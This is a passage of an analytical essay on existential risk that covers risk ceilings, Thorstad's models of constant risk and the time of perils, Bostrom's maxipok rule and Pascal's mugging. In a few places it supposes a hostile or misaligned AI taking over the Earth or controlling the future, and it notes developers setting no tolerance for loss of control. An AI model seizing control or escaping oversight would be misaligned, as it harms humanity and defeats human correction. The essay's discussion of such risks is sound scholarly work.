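A year later, Tonn and Stiefel (2014) considered in *Human extinction risk and uncertainty* what a society should do when its best estimates of the risk exceed the acceptable level. They gave the risk over 1,000 years as a range between a lower and an upper probability, and matched such ranges with six levels of action. These run from doing nothing (Level I) to going onto an extreme war footing and organizing economies around reducing the risk (Level VI). The right level also depends on whether people adopt an outlook of having no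 regrets, being fair to later generations, or maintaining their options.

A scale like this is more useful than a single limit because it allows responses between indifference and total mobilization. Any range that researchers could defend would lie entirely above a limit of 10^-20, so that limit would not help anyone choose between Level II and Level VI.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a forecasting tournament to estimate the yearly extinction risk once engineered pandemics become possible. The estimate is 1.6 in a million based on forecasts by superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, and 2.3 in 10,000 based on forecasts by experts in the field. Humanity would have a 99.8 percent chance of surviving a thousand years at the lower risk and an 80 percent chance at the higher one. Both risks are more than a billion times Kent's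 limit of 1 in 10^15, so both are unacceptable under that limit, even though one is about 140 times as large as the other.

### Limits and expected value

Halving the larger of those two risks does 140 times as much good as halving the smaller, so people who compare expected values would treat the two forecasts very differently. Beckstead and colleagues say people should reduce a catastrophic risk when they can do so "at an acceptable cost". Expected-value reasoning gives people a reason to act on a risk of any size and a way to decide what to do first.

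A ceiling on acceptable risk can rank priorities badly. Suppose the same money could either halve a yearly pandemic risk of 1 in 10,000 or nearly eliminate a yearly collider risk of 1 in a trillion. Only the collider work would bring a danger below Kent's limit, but the pandemic work would remove 50 million times as much risk. A strict ceiling could also prevent a test of asteroid defences that carried a tiny risk, even if the defences would save far more lives on average than the test would take.

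Kent accepted part of this objection. Basic physics might lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and the chance of that, though small, could easily exceed 1 in 10^15. A limit that ignores such benefits may be too strict. But he thought anyone who relies on these benefits should say so, instead of calling the risk negligible.

He was less persuaded by the objection that strict limits would halt progress. Physicists could probably have put much lower upper bounds on the collider risk by doing more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments. Some interesting experiments might have to wait, and a few might never happen. If the policy proved impossible to apply consistently, society would have to reconsider it, but he saw no reason to assume this in advance.

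His reply works well for a new experiment, which people can postpone, but much less well for the total risk of extinction, because nobody can postpone asteroids or uninvent nuclear weapons. For these dangers, Tonn's limit can be used to measure how far humanity falls short of what it owes to later generations. That shortfall may be a good reason to do more, but choosing what to do requires estimates of how much each action would help and what it would cost.

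People can agree on a risk ceiling before a particular project is at stake, which gives ceilings one advantage over expected-value reasoning. Kent wanted experts with nothing to gain from an experiment to help set the limit, because the physicists who declared the collider safe had worked out their standards as they went along. Under expected-value reasoning, anyone who expects enormous benefits can justify an enormous risk, as the planner in Jones's model of AI sometimes does.

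### Limits for AI

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that AI developers set a *risk tolerance*, eventually as a number calculated by multiplying probability by severity. It takes aviation as a model. American regulators require that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. For an aircraft carrying 200 people, Kent's method would convert this to a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 5 trillion, a few hundred times higher than the figure he derived from nuclear waste.

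The framework does not make that calculation. Its example of a tolerance is a chance of at most 10 percent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It found that no AI developer explicitly set its tolerance in the recommended way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) likewise found no company that expressed its tolerance as probability times severity. Elon Musk's xAI came closer than most to setting a numerical tolerance, with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from misuse, but it set no tolerance for losing control of an AI.

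*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that rare and very severe events are hard to quantify, but it also calls for thresholds precise enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model. An extinction limit can be stated precisely, but evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model meets it, just as the forecasters disagreed about pandemics.

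*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates how much consumption society should give up to remove the risk, which avoids the need to set a limit. In its model, AI brings either great abundance or disaster, and a planner can guarantee the abundance by giving up a fixed share of consumption every year. The planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. Even on the estimates of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher whose figures are among the lowest of any expert's, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption.

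## Does the case weaken if the danger never passes?

The need to survive every later century limits how much good it does to reduce extinction risk today. Matheny counted 1.6 million years of human life as the benefit of avoiding extinction. A species can expect to last that long only if its total risk averages about 1 in 16,000 per century, but the experts in the 2008 poll that Bostrom cites put the risk for this century at 19 percent. If the risk stayed that high, humanity could expect to last only about four more centuries, so stopping an asteroid would save a few hundred years on average instead of 1.6 million.

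### If every century is equally dangerous

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils*, worked out what follows, using a model that Ord had devised. He developed the argument in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose that every century of human life is worth *v*, that each carries the same risk of extinction *r*, and that a century counts only if humanity survives it. The future is then worth:

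*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

That is 4*v* if the risk is 20 percent per century, and 999*v* if it is 0.1 percent.

Now suppose that a project removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and does nothing about later ones. It raises the chance of surviving the century by *f* × *r*. Surviving is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything afterwards, which comes to *v*/*r*. The gain is:

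*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

If the risk is the same every century, the value of halving this century's risk doesn't depend on how large the risk is. Suppose a century of human life has value *v*. Halving a 20 percent risk raises the chance of a future worth 5*v* by 10 percentage points, a gain of 0.5*v*. Halving a 0.1 percent risk raises the chance of a future worth 1,000*v* by 0.05 percentage points, which is also a gain of 0.5*v*. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only *v*.

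In this model, removing a fixed number of percentage points of risk does less good in a more dangerous world, though the opposite may seem natural. Ord had also observed this in *The precipice*. A cut of 0.1 points is worth 0.5*v* if the risk is 0.2 percent per century, but only 0.005*v* if it is 20 percent.

Projects that reduce risk for longer add more value, but not astronomically more. Eliminating all risk for the next ten centuries adds 10*v*. If the risk is 20 percent per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth adds about 0.56*v*, and permanently cutting it by nine tenths adds 45*v*.

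A century of human life is still a great deal. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. If all of that were extinction risk, and the total stayed at 20 percent per century with 10 billion lives in each, the package would save:

0.001 × 5 × 10 billion = 50 million lives

The package would cost $8,000 per life saved, roughly twice what the best charities need. With the 0.5-point reduction in risk that Shulman and Thornley think more realistic, the cost falls to $1,600, less than those charities need. In a reply to Thorstad on the EA Forum, Ord accepted that permanently high risk would reduce the benefits of prevention from "overwhelming" to "large".

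### If later centuries are worth more

Future centuries may hold more people or better lives than this one. The table gives Thorstad's figures for the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, where *v* is now the value of the present century.

| Growth in the value of a century | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| In proportion to time | 0.5*v* | 50*v* |
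| With the square of time | 4.5*v* | 50,000*v* |
| With the cube of time | 60.5*v* | 75 million *v* |

Growth always helps, but much more when the risk is low, because humanity then has time to reach the more valuable later centuries. The last row represents settlers spreading through space in all directions. Thorstad thinks they would have to start soon to make much difference.

A commenter discussing *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* on the EA Forum objected that these curves rise too slowly at first. A civilization that used most of the Sun's energy might make each century over a billion times as valuable as ours, then stop growing. If value jumps to a billion times today's level after ten centuries and the risk stays at 20 percent, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 11 million *v*. If the jump comes after a hundred centuries, the same cut is worth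 only 0.12*v*, because humanity would almost certainly be extinct by then.

Constant risk doesn't defeat the astronomical argument for someone who expects a vast civilization within the next thousand years or so. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog also relies on this possibility in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), arguing that a doomed civilization could still create enormous numbers of happy digital minds before it ended.

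### If the danger passes

The other way to restore the argument is the time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to Sagan's book *Pale Blue Dot*. Sagan imagined that many civilizations discover technologies powerful enough to destroy them. Some learn to limit what those technologies may do, and the others perish.

Suppose that the risk falls to 0.01 percent per century as soon as this century ends. The later centuries are then worth 9,999*v*, so surviving this one is worth 10,000*v*. One percentage point of risk now is worth:

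0.01 × 10,000*v* = 100*v*

With a constant risk of 20 percent, the same one-point reduction in risk was worth 0.05*v*, or 2,000 times less. Bostrom's 2003 comparison of delay and risk needed something like the assumption that the danger passes, because it treated a civilization that had settled the supercluster as likely to last as long as the galaxies.

The hypothesis strengthens the case this much only if the danger passes soon and the later risk is very low. The next table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, assuming the risk is 20 percent per century until the danger passes.

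| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad compares humanity facing existential risk to a person with a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only for the weekend, it makes sense for the person to try hard to stay alive. If it lasts all year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

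### Why would the risk fall?

People who think existential risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will presumably be even more powerful, so they need a reason to expect it to be less dangerous.

Carl Shulman thinks the risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries. The EA Forum entry *Duration of the time of perils* lists some of his reasons. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detection and sterilization would stop engineered diseases. Countries that stayed out of a war could survive the nuclear winter that followed. Local production would make economies easier to rebuild.

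Settling space would also help, since one disaster could no longer kill everyone. Thorstad accepts this for asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 this century, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risk. Thorstad doubts that Mars would be out of reach for a hostile AI able to take over the Earth, or for terrorists able to infect everyone on it. One commenter replied that a Martian colony would have airlocks, close monitoring and probably some warning. Settlements around distant stars would be safer, because nothing can reach them faster than light, but building them would take many centuries.

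An economic argument comes from a 2020 working paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner. Richer people value survival more relative to consumption, as in Jones's model, so they should move workers and research into safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, the risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety, and under some conditions it eventually heads towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he has two main objections:

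- The largest risks come from technology itself more than from consumption, and safety research can create new ones. A system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also steer them towards it.
- The model assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety. In practice, each country would prefer others to pay, and politicians think about the next election.

Sagan and Ord also hope humanity will become wiser. Ord writes of virtues a civilization can have as a whole, such as patience and unity. Thorstad asks how much difference such virtues could make. If a country with 5 percent of the world's people started to care about everyone equally, it would have twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. That is a big increase, but cutting the risk from 20 percent to 0.01 percent means making it 2,000 times smaller.

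A few careless generations could also undo the work of many careful ones. A single generation that runs a 1 in 10 risk reduces humanity's chance of survival about as much as 100,000 generations that each run a risk of 1 in a million. Ord has proposed a constitution for humanity that would limit each generation to a shrinking share of a fixed total risk, but nobody knows how to make later generations obey it.

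*High risk, low reward* leaves out AI, on the grounds that the subject is too large for one paper. This is a serious omission, because many people who expect a dangerous century think AI will be the greatest danger and will also bring the dangerous period to an end. Shulman suggests that safe AI systems could block dangerous ones and enforce bans on weapons for billions of years. Another commenter saw AI as a danger that people face only once, because a first superhuman AI that doesn't destroy humanity will have a head start over any later AI that tries. Neither argument shows that anyone will build the safe system first, but if someone did, the risk could fall much faster than growing wealth or wisdom would reduce it.

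### What happens to the published estimates?

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad recalculated several well-known figures. Bostrom had claimed in 2013 that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives:

10^−8 × 10^16 = 10^8

Bostrom's 10^16 lives stretch over a billion years. For humanity to have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting that long, existential risk must average less than about 1 in 540,000 per century. Thorstad concludes that this apparently tiny reduction in risk is really enormous, since it requires safety in ten million centuries that people today can hardly influence.

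Ord answered that Bostrom's project doesn't have to make the later risk very low itself. It only has to get humanity through the present danger, as long as there is some chance that the risk later becomes very low for other reasons. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the project is worth about 100,000 lives instead of 100 million. Ord pointed out that relatives of the nautilus, a shelled sea creature, have survived for about 500 million years, so such low risks do occur. But their survival shows only how low natural risk can be, and humans also face risks from their own inventions.

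Thorstad also recalculated Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates for their $250 billion biosecurity programme. They had assumed that humanity would otherwise last about a million years. Thorstad instead assumed a total risk of 20 percent per century, most of it from other causes.

| Biological extinction risk per century | Original cost per life-year | Total risk of 20%, programme works in every century | Total risk of 20%, programme works only this century |
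|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13 to $0.50 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $62,500 to $3.1 million |

(The top figure in the first row corrects an apparent slip in Thorstad's table, which has $5.)

Bed nets, at less than $100 per life-year, are more cost-effective than the programme in nearly every case in the last two columns, but these columns assume that the 20 percent risk never falls. With a constant total risk of 1 percent, the programme in the middle row costs $18 to $50 per life-year if it works in every century, as before, and $1,800 to $5,000 if it works only in this one. Ord thought it less contentious to assume that humanity would last a million years, the lifespan of a typical species, than to assume that the risk would stay high permanently.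 He added that a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would be enough to raise the average above a million years.

Thorstad's third complaint is that these estimates assume people will fill the available space. The demographers Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will be born. Ord thinks the number of people the Earth can support is a better guide to future population than birth rates extended over millions of years. He also thinks that adding a scenario of permanent decline would hardly change the average.

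Slower growth weakens the case even if people settle space. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compared spending $1 million on global health with spending it on preventing extinction over the next thousand years, after which people would spread into space at a tenth of the speed of light. In his model, prevention is the better choice if the later risk is below 1.34 percent per century. Thorstad assumed that each settlement would need a thousand years to grow before sending people to another star. The limit then drops to 0.145 percent, which is harder to meet but still well above the 0.01 percent that time of perils arguments often assume.

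### Is a small chance of safety enough?

Many defenders think that the time of perils hypothesis doesn't have to be probable. Richard Yetter Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes already makes the stakes high on average. Take someone who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the risk will fall to 0.01 percent after this century, and a 99 percent chance that it will stay at 20 percent. The value of one percentage point is then:

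(0.01 × 100*v*) + (0.99 × 0.05*v*) = about 1.05*v*

If there is a 1% chance that the danger eventually passes, the expected value of reducing risk now is about a hundredth of what it would be if safety were certain, but 21 times what it would be with no hope of safety. With these figures, the possibility of safety contributes more than half of the expected value as long as its probability is above about 1 in 2,000.

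Thorstad replied in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, an essay from December 2025, that defenders need an argument for the 1 percent. The hypothesis claims that the risk is very high now, that it will fall at least ten-thousandfold within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million years. He compared it to the claim that everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, which he would give a probability below 10^−100. He also warned that each appeal to a small chance lowers the value of prevention, so defenders can't use the same reply against every objection.

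Yetter Chappell responded that the hypothesis is far more credible than the carols, and that Thorstad's published paper had only called the arguments for it inconclusive. This is a fair objection to the paper, because an inconclusive argument can still justify a probability of several percent. A probability far below 1 in 2,000 would need a separate argument, and Thorstad's doubts about space, wealth and wisdom don't provide one as long as AI is left out.

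Uncertainty about the risk is not enough to support the defenders' case. Suppose the risk has an equal chance of being 20 percent in every century or 0.01 percent in every century. The future is then worth about 5,000*v* on average, but removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth only 0.1*v* in either case. The gain is small because a long future is likely only if the risk is low, and then there is little risk to remove. The defenders' case therefore depends on the chance that the risk is high now and low later.

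A slow decline in risk may not be enough either. One commenter on Yetter Chappell's post noted that if the risk falls in inverse proportion to time, an endless future has infinite expected value. But if the risk is 1 in 5 this century, 1 in 6 in the next, 1 in 7 after that, and so on, humanity can expect to last only about 58 centuries over a billion years. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth about 0.7*v*. A decline this slow makes prevention astronomically valuable only if later centuries are also worth much more than ours.

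### What evidence would help?

Waiting to see whether humanity survives would take too long to show whether the danger had passed. If the risk were 20 percent per century, humanity would have an 80 percent chance of surviving the next century, so surviving it would be only weak evidence that the danger had passed. The chance of surviving ten centuries would be 11 percent, so surviving that long would be fairly strong evidence that the risk had been lower.

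The distant past is not much more informative. Humanity's long survival shows that the risk used to be low, so any high risk must be recent. One commenter thought a return to low risk would be no stranger than permanent danger. Another replied that if large changes are rare, the present danger will probably last.

Evidence about particular dangers would be more useful. For engineered diseases, researchers could compare how quickly the cost of making a pathogen is falling with how quickly the cost of detecting and stopping one is. They could use records of laboratory accidents and nuclear near misses to check whether people get better at handling a dangerous technology with experience. For space, the test is whether a settlement could survive for decades without supplies from Earth. For AI, it is whether developers can make very capable systems reliably safe, and whether those systems can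 stop unsafe ones.

How governments behave after a disaster is also evidence of whether humanity is becoming more patient. In a 2025 interview with Pierson and Gibert, in *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, Thorstad said the world had already become complacent about pandemics after COVID-19. He also said he doesn't think existential risk is very high. His models start from a 20 percent risk because many of the people he is arguing against believe that figure.

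## What does the maxipok rule say, and how did Bostrom defend it?

If the danger can pass, the obvious aim is to get humanity through it, and in 2013 Bostrom defended the maxipok rule as a way to do so. His own reason for expecting the danger to pass was that a civilization that had already invented nearly everything would have few dangerous technologies left to discover.

Maxipok is the rule that people should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom had proposed it in almost the same words in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he called it "a kind of satisficing rule". Satisficing means settling for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Because maxipok counts every outcome without an existential catastrophe as OK, it doesn't distinguish a future that barely qualifies from a much better one. In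 a reply to Beckstead quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*, Bostrom acknowledged that this shortcut works best if likely futures are either very good or very bad.

Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impartial concern for humanity, and accepted that there are other moral aims. He complained that such altruism is scarce and that people waste it on projects that feel good. He also argued that altruists can't leave the work to governments, because even a world government would capture only a small part of the benefit of preventing extinction. Most of the benefit would go to people not yet born.

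Concern about existential risk can justify drastic acts because so much is at stake. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom argued that a country might have to launch a preemptive attack on another if nothing else would stop a technology that would probably destroy the biosphere. By 2013, he was warning that speculation about such risks could become an excuse for aggression or oppressive security services, and that bungled attempts at prevention could easily raise existential risk.

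### What counts as an OK outcome?

The answer depends on whether humanity reaches *technological maturity*, which means having close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible. Bostrom listed four ways to fail:

- *Human extinction*: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- *Permanent stagnation*: humanity survives but never gets there.
- *Flawed realization*: humanity gets there in a way that permanently rules out most of the possible value.
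- *Subsequent ruination*: humanity gets there with good prospects and later ruins them.

Bostrom would count human extinction as a success if it happened because the universe eventually became unable to support life, and humanity had by then achieved a reasonably large part of what it could.

The rule has to cover the whole list because an action can lower one of these risks and raise another. Suppose worldwide surveillance would stop terrorists from building a doomsday weapon, cutting the chance of extinction from 10 to 6 percent, but would raise the chance of permanent tyranny from 2 to 7 percent. Someone who cared only about extinction would accept the surveillance, but someone following maxipok would reject it because it raises the total chance of catastrophe from 12 to 13 percent.

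### Why not plan for the worst case?

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Bostrom thought it has absurd implications for existential risk, because no action can remove the risk entirely. For example, a change in the physical state of empty space might have started in a distant galaxy a billion years ago and be about to destroy the Earth. The worst case of every action is therefore that humanity ends soon, so maximin compares actions only by how well they would turn out if that were certain. Under this rule, throwing a party would be better than funding a programme that halved the risk, because people would pay for the programme and die anyway.

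### Three sizes of future

To show how much depends on an OK outcome, Bostrom estimated the size of three possible futures. The smallest is the future on Earth that gave 10^16 lives. For the other two, he estimated the number of stars within reach. He calculated how much ordinary matter there is in a sphere with a radius of about 15 billion light years, and assumed roughly one star like the Sun for every hundred solar masses. That gives 3 × 10^19 stars, three million times his 2003 figure for the Virgo Supercluster.

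He then assumed that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years:

3 × 10^16 planets × 10^9 people × 10^9 years = 3 × 10^34 life-years

For simulated minds, he used the same computing figures as in 2003, so each star supports 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^25 minds at a time. He assumed that stars last 5 billion years on average:

3 × 10^19 stars × 10^25 minds × 5 × 10^9 years = 1.5 × 10^54 life-years

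| Future | Life-years | Lives of a century each |
|---|---|---|
| People on Earth | 10^18 | 10^16 |
| People on many planets | About 10^34 | About 10^32 |
| Simulated minds | About 10^54 | About 10^52 |

Bostrom described the two larger totals as lower bounds. His number of stars is cautious, since *Beyond Existential Risk* estimates that about 10^22 star systems are within reach, over 300 times as many. His proportion of habitable planets is a guess, though he noted that the total would still be astronomical if it were off by a few orders of magnitude either way.

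He also expressed the largest future as 10^71 computing operations, which is too low. He seems to have multiplied years by operations per second without converting the years into seconds. The correct figure is over 10^78, but the error doesn't affect his estimate of the number of lives.

### Checking the multiplications

Bostrom's calculation is correct for the smallest future, where cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, gains 100 million lives. Thorstad points out that this works only if 10^−8 is subtracted from the probability of catastrophe. If the risk were 20 percent and fell by that fraction of itself, the gain would be a fifth as large, or 20 million lives.

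For the largest future, Bostrom gave the estimate of 10^52 lives only a 1 percent chance of being correct. He then considered a cut in risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10^−20:

10^52 × 0.01 × 10^−20 = 10^30 lives

Bostrom wrote that this cut in risk would be worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", or 10^20 lives. Readers in the EA Forum thread *help me understand this expected value calculation* worked out that he had understated his own result by a factor of ten billion. The blog post *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quotes a critic who shrank the figure further by turning "a hundred billion times as much" into "100 billion more lives". The critic also complained that such arguments create a false sense of precision by attaching probabilities to beliefs.

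The corrected sum raises the estimated value of prevention, but it doesn't justify more confidence in the conclusion. Nearly all of the expected value now comes from the most speculative future, one of simulated minds. That future would contribute more expected value than the whole future on Earth unless its probability were below 10^−36, and Bostrom admitted that extremely small probabilities raise unresolved problems.

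Much of Bostrom's case holds even on his smallest estimate of the future, 10^16 lives. On that estimate, saving a billion lives is worth as much as lowering existential risk by 1 in 10 million, since 10^9 ÷ 10^16 is 10^−7. Bostrom concluded that if someone did save a billion people, the effect on existential risk, good or bad, would almost certainly matter more than the lives saved. This is uncomfortable for donors, because nobody knows whether the effect would be good or bad. It is also a problem for efforts to reduce existential risk, since a project meant to lower the risk by 1 in 10 million could easily raise it by as much.

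### Reasons that don't depend on adding up lives

In 2003, Bostrom wrote for utilitarians. In 2013 he added reasons for people with other moral views, the first of which drew on the philosopher Robert Adams. Adams wrote in 1989 that people owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project, which includes working for a more just society, pursuing science and art, and raising children who will have children of their own. An existential catastrophe would end or severely limit that project.

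This kind of loyalty doesn't necessarily grow with the number of lives. A project with 10^52 participants isn't obviously more worth continuing than one with 10^16, so Adams's view gives little support for trading a billion lives for a tiny reduction in risk. His view also fits maxipok imperfectly, because he valued continuity with the past and might not have recognized a galaxy of simulated minds with no human traditions as humanity's future, even if it passed Bostrom's test.

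Knutzen, who developed the related idea of unfinished business, distinguishes the value of continuing an activity from the value of completing it. Art can go on forever without approaching a goal, but science aims to understand nature and can make progress towards that aim. A short future in which science succeeds might therefore be preferable to a longer, happier one with little progress. Knutzen thinks this gives people some reason to want humanity to survive, but leaves open how strong that reason is.

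Bostrom also suggested that people have a duty to preserve what their ancestors left them and pass it on. Kaczmarek and Beard (2020), in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, similarly argue that if everyone agreed to let humanity die out, they would wrong the people who gave up life, limb or livelihood for posterity, because they would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. Finneron-Burns (2022), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, objects that it is unclear what it means to realize the benefits of a sacrifice. She adds that the argument assumes, without support, that existing is an important benefit to the people who come to exist. Many defenders of person-affecting views would reject that assumption. Even if the argument shows that people who cause extinction act wrongly, it doesn't settle how much anyone should spend on stopping an asteroid.

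An existential catastrophe would also frustrate many strong preferences. Bostrom thought it plausible that most people would support reducing the risk after reasonable deliberation, even if future generations had no say. The American and Chinese surveys described earlier, which also appear in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, only partly support this view. Participants thought preventing extinction deserved far more resources, but they did not consider it the top priority. These results aren't decisive, because a survey is a poor substitute for public deliberation.

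Some philosophers see little reason of any kind to prolong humanity's existence. Bostrom cited James Lenman, who argues that it hardly matters when humanity dies out as long as it isn't too soon.

### Keeping options open

Bostrom also argued from doubt about what is valuable. He imagined a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might pick a future that looked wonderful but was a terrible mistake. If people today could be that wrong, they should leave the choice to successors who understand more, which requires avoiding extinction. The benefit of being able to decide later is known as *option value*.

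Option value can make survival worthwhile even for a pessimist. Suppose someone gives the future a 40 percent chance of being worth 100 and a 60 percent chance of being worth −100 because of the suffering in it. Survival is then worth −20 on average. But if later generations would recognize a bad future in time and painlessly end it, the bad cases are worth 0, and survival is worth 40. Bostrom considered this possibility in a footnote, where he wrote that humanity should ideally acquire the means of "collective euthanasia" in case long deliberation favored a quick end, which he thought fairly unlikely.

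*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, an EA Forum post, objects that people in a terrible future are very unlikely to make that choice. If they were able to reflect carefully and act together, their world would probably not be so terrible. The post quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who expect most of the harm to come from futures under indifferent or malicious control, for example by misaligned AI. If later generations ended only one in ten of the bad futures, survival in the example would be worth:

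0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 0.9 × 100 = −14

They would have to end a third of them for survival to break even.

Successors with good intentions might lose the option too. Anthony DiGiovanni, also quoted in the post, notes that if people settle space before they have thought carefully about values, the distances between settlements could make it very hard to coordinate later. One commenter distrusted even thoughtful human successors, because many people favor harsh retribution or might accept enormous suffering in exchange for enormous happiness. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that a dictator might understand what is good and not care, or might avoid any argument that could change their mind.

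Bostrom's own version partly avoids the objection because he asked for more than survival. He wanted successors with sounder judgment, better coordination, greater resources and uncorrupted values. Such people would probably choose well. But preventing extinction is then only part of the task, and perhaps not the hardest. Lukas Gloor, another writer quoted in the post, thinks option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important, but not a top priority for someone who sees only a small chance that creating good futures matters as much as avoiding bad ones.

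### A safe path instead of a stable state

People usually call a way of life sustainable if it could continue for a long time. Bostrom thought this was the wrong goal for humanity at present, and compared humanity to a rocket in midair. A rocket can stay on the launch pad or drift through space for a very long time, but in between it is burning fuel that will soon run out. If the crew slowed the rocket to a hover, it would stay up longer but then crash. It would be better to use the fuel to escape the Earth's gravity.

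Bostrom argued that humanity should look for a path of development that is likely to avoid catastrophe, even if no stage of it could last. This doesn't mean developing as fast as possible. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where one ball might represent a weapon that almost anyone could make and nobody could stop. Nuclear weapons might have been like that if they hadn't required a rare material. Humanity may therefore need better coordination and judgment before it acquires certain technologies.

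Bostrom's rocket comparison is a good reason not to try to freeze the world in its present state, but it assumes that humanity can reach a lasting safe state, as a rocket can reach orbit. If each new level of technology is as dangerous as the last, as in Thorstad's models with constant risk, advancing faster only brings the next danger sooner. Bostrom also acknowledged that, unlike the rocket's fuel problem, minimizing existential risk has no known solution. He suggested that the most cost-effective step for now might be to fund research on the risks and on ways to reduce them.

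## Can a tiny chance of an enormous gain carry the argument?

In the largest future Bostrom considers, 10^52 lives are at stake, so cutting existential risk by 10^−20 has a higher expected value than saving billions of people for certain. The same method, multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous gain, can favor acting on any promise if the promise is large enough. People in Bostrom's circle had worried about this years before he published those numbers, because a liar can promise any amount.

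### The mugger

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), which imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes. The number 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the chance that the threat is real is far greater than 1 in 3^^^^3.

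Under one formal account of rational belief, a hypothesis is less probable the longer its shortest description is. But some gigantic numbers, such as 3↑↑↑↑3, have very short descriptions, so the size of the threat can grow much faster than its probability falls. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to reason this way would let such threats override everything else. One reply is that the stranger might just as well kill people because someone paid. This works only if the two possibilities cancel exactly, because with numbers this large the slightest difference between their probabilities would determine whether to pay. Yudkowsky would not have paid, but could not satisfactorily explain why.

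Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, made the victim Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that a chance of infinite happiness makes it worth betting on God. The mugger has forgotten to bring a gun, so he offers a deal. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him. If he hands it over, the mugger will use magic to give him another 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 10 quadrillion:

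1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion = 100 expected days

Pascal hands over the wallet because he accepts that each happy day is worth as much as the one before, that later days count as much as earlier ones, and that the best option is the one with the highest expected value. Every number in the deal is finite, so the paradoxes of infinity don't explain his choice. Bostrom's case for preventing extinction uses much the same assumptions as Pascal's reasoning.

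### How much should anyone trust a rough estimate?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had met many people who thought that charities working to prevent extinction must be the best ones, because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough to make them so. He replied in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011) that people should combine a rough estimate of expected value with what they already know about how much good actions usually do.

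His simplest example was a website that ranks beers. It gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66, then averages them with the real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews scores only 3.97, while one with a hundred scores 4.88, because the starting assumption matters less as evidence accumulates.

Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for charity. Suppose that the value of ordinary actions follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that a particular action is worth *X*, and the typical error in such an estimate is *s*. The adjusted estimate is then:

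*X* ÷ (1 + *s*²)

| Claimed value | Adjusted value if the typical error is 1 | Adjusted value if the typical error equals the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.001 |

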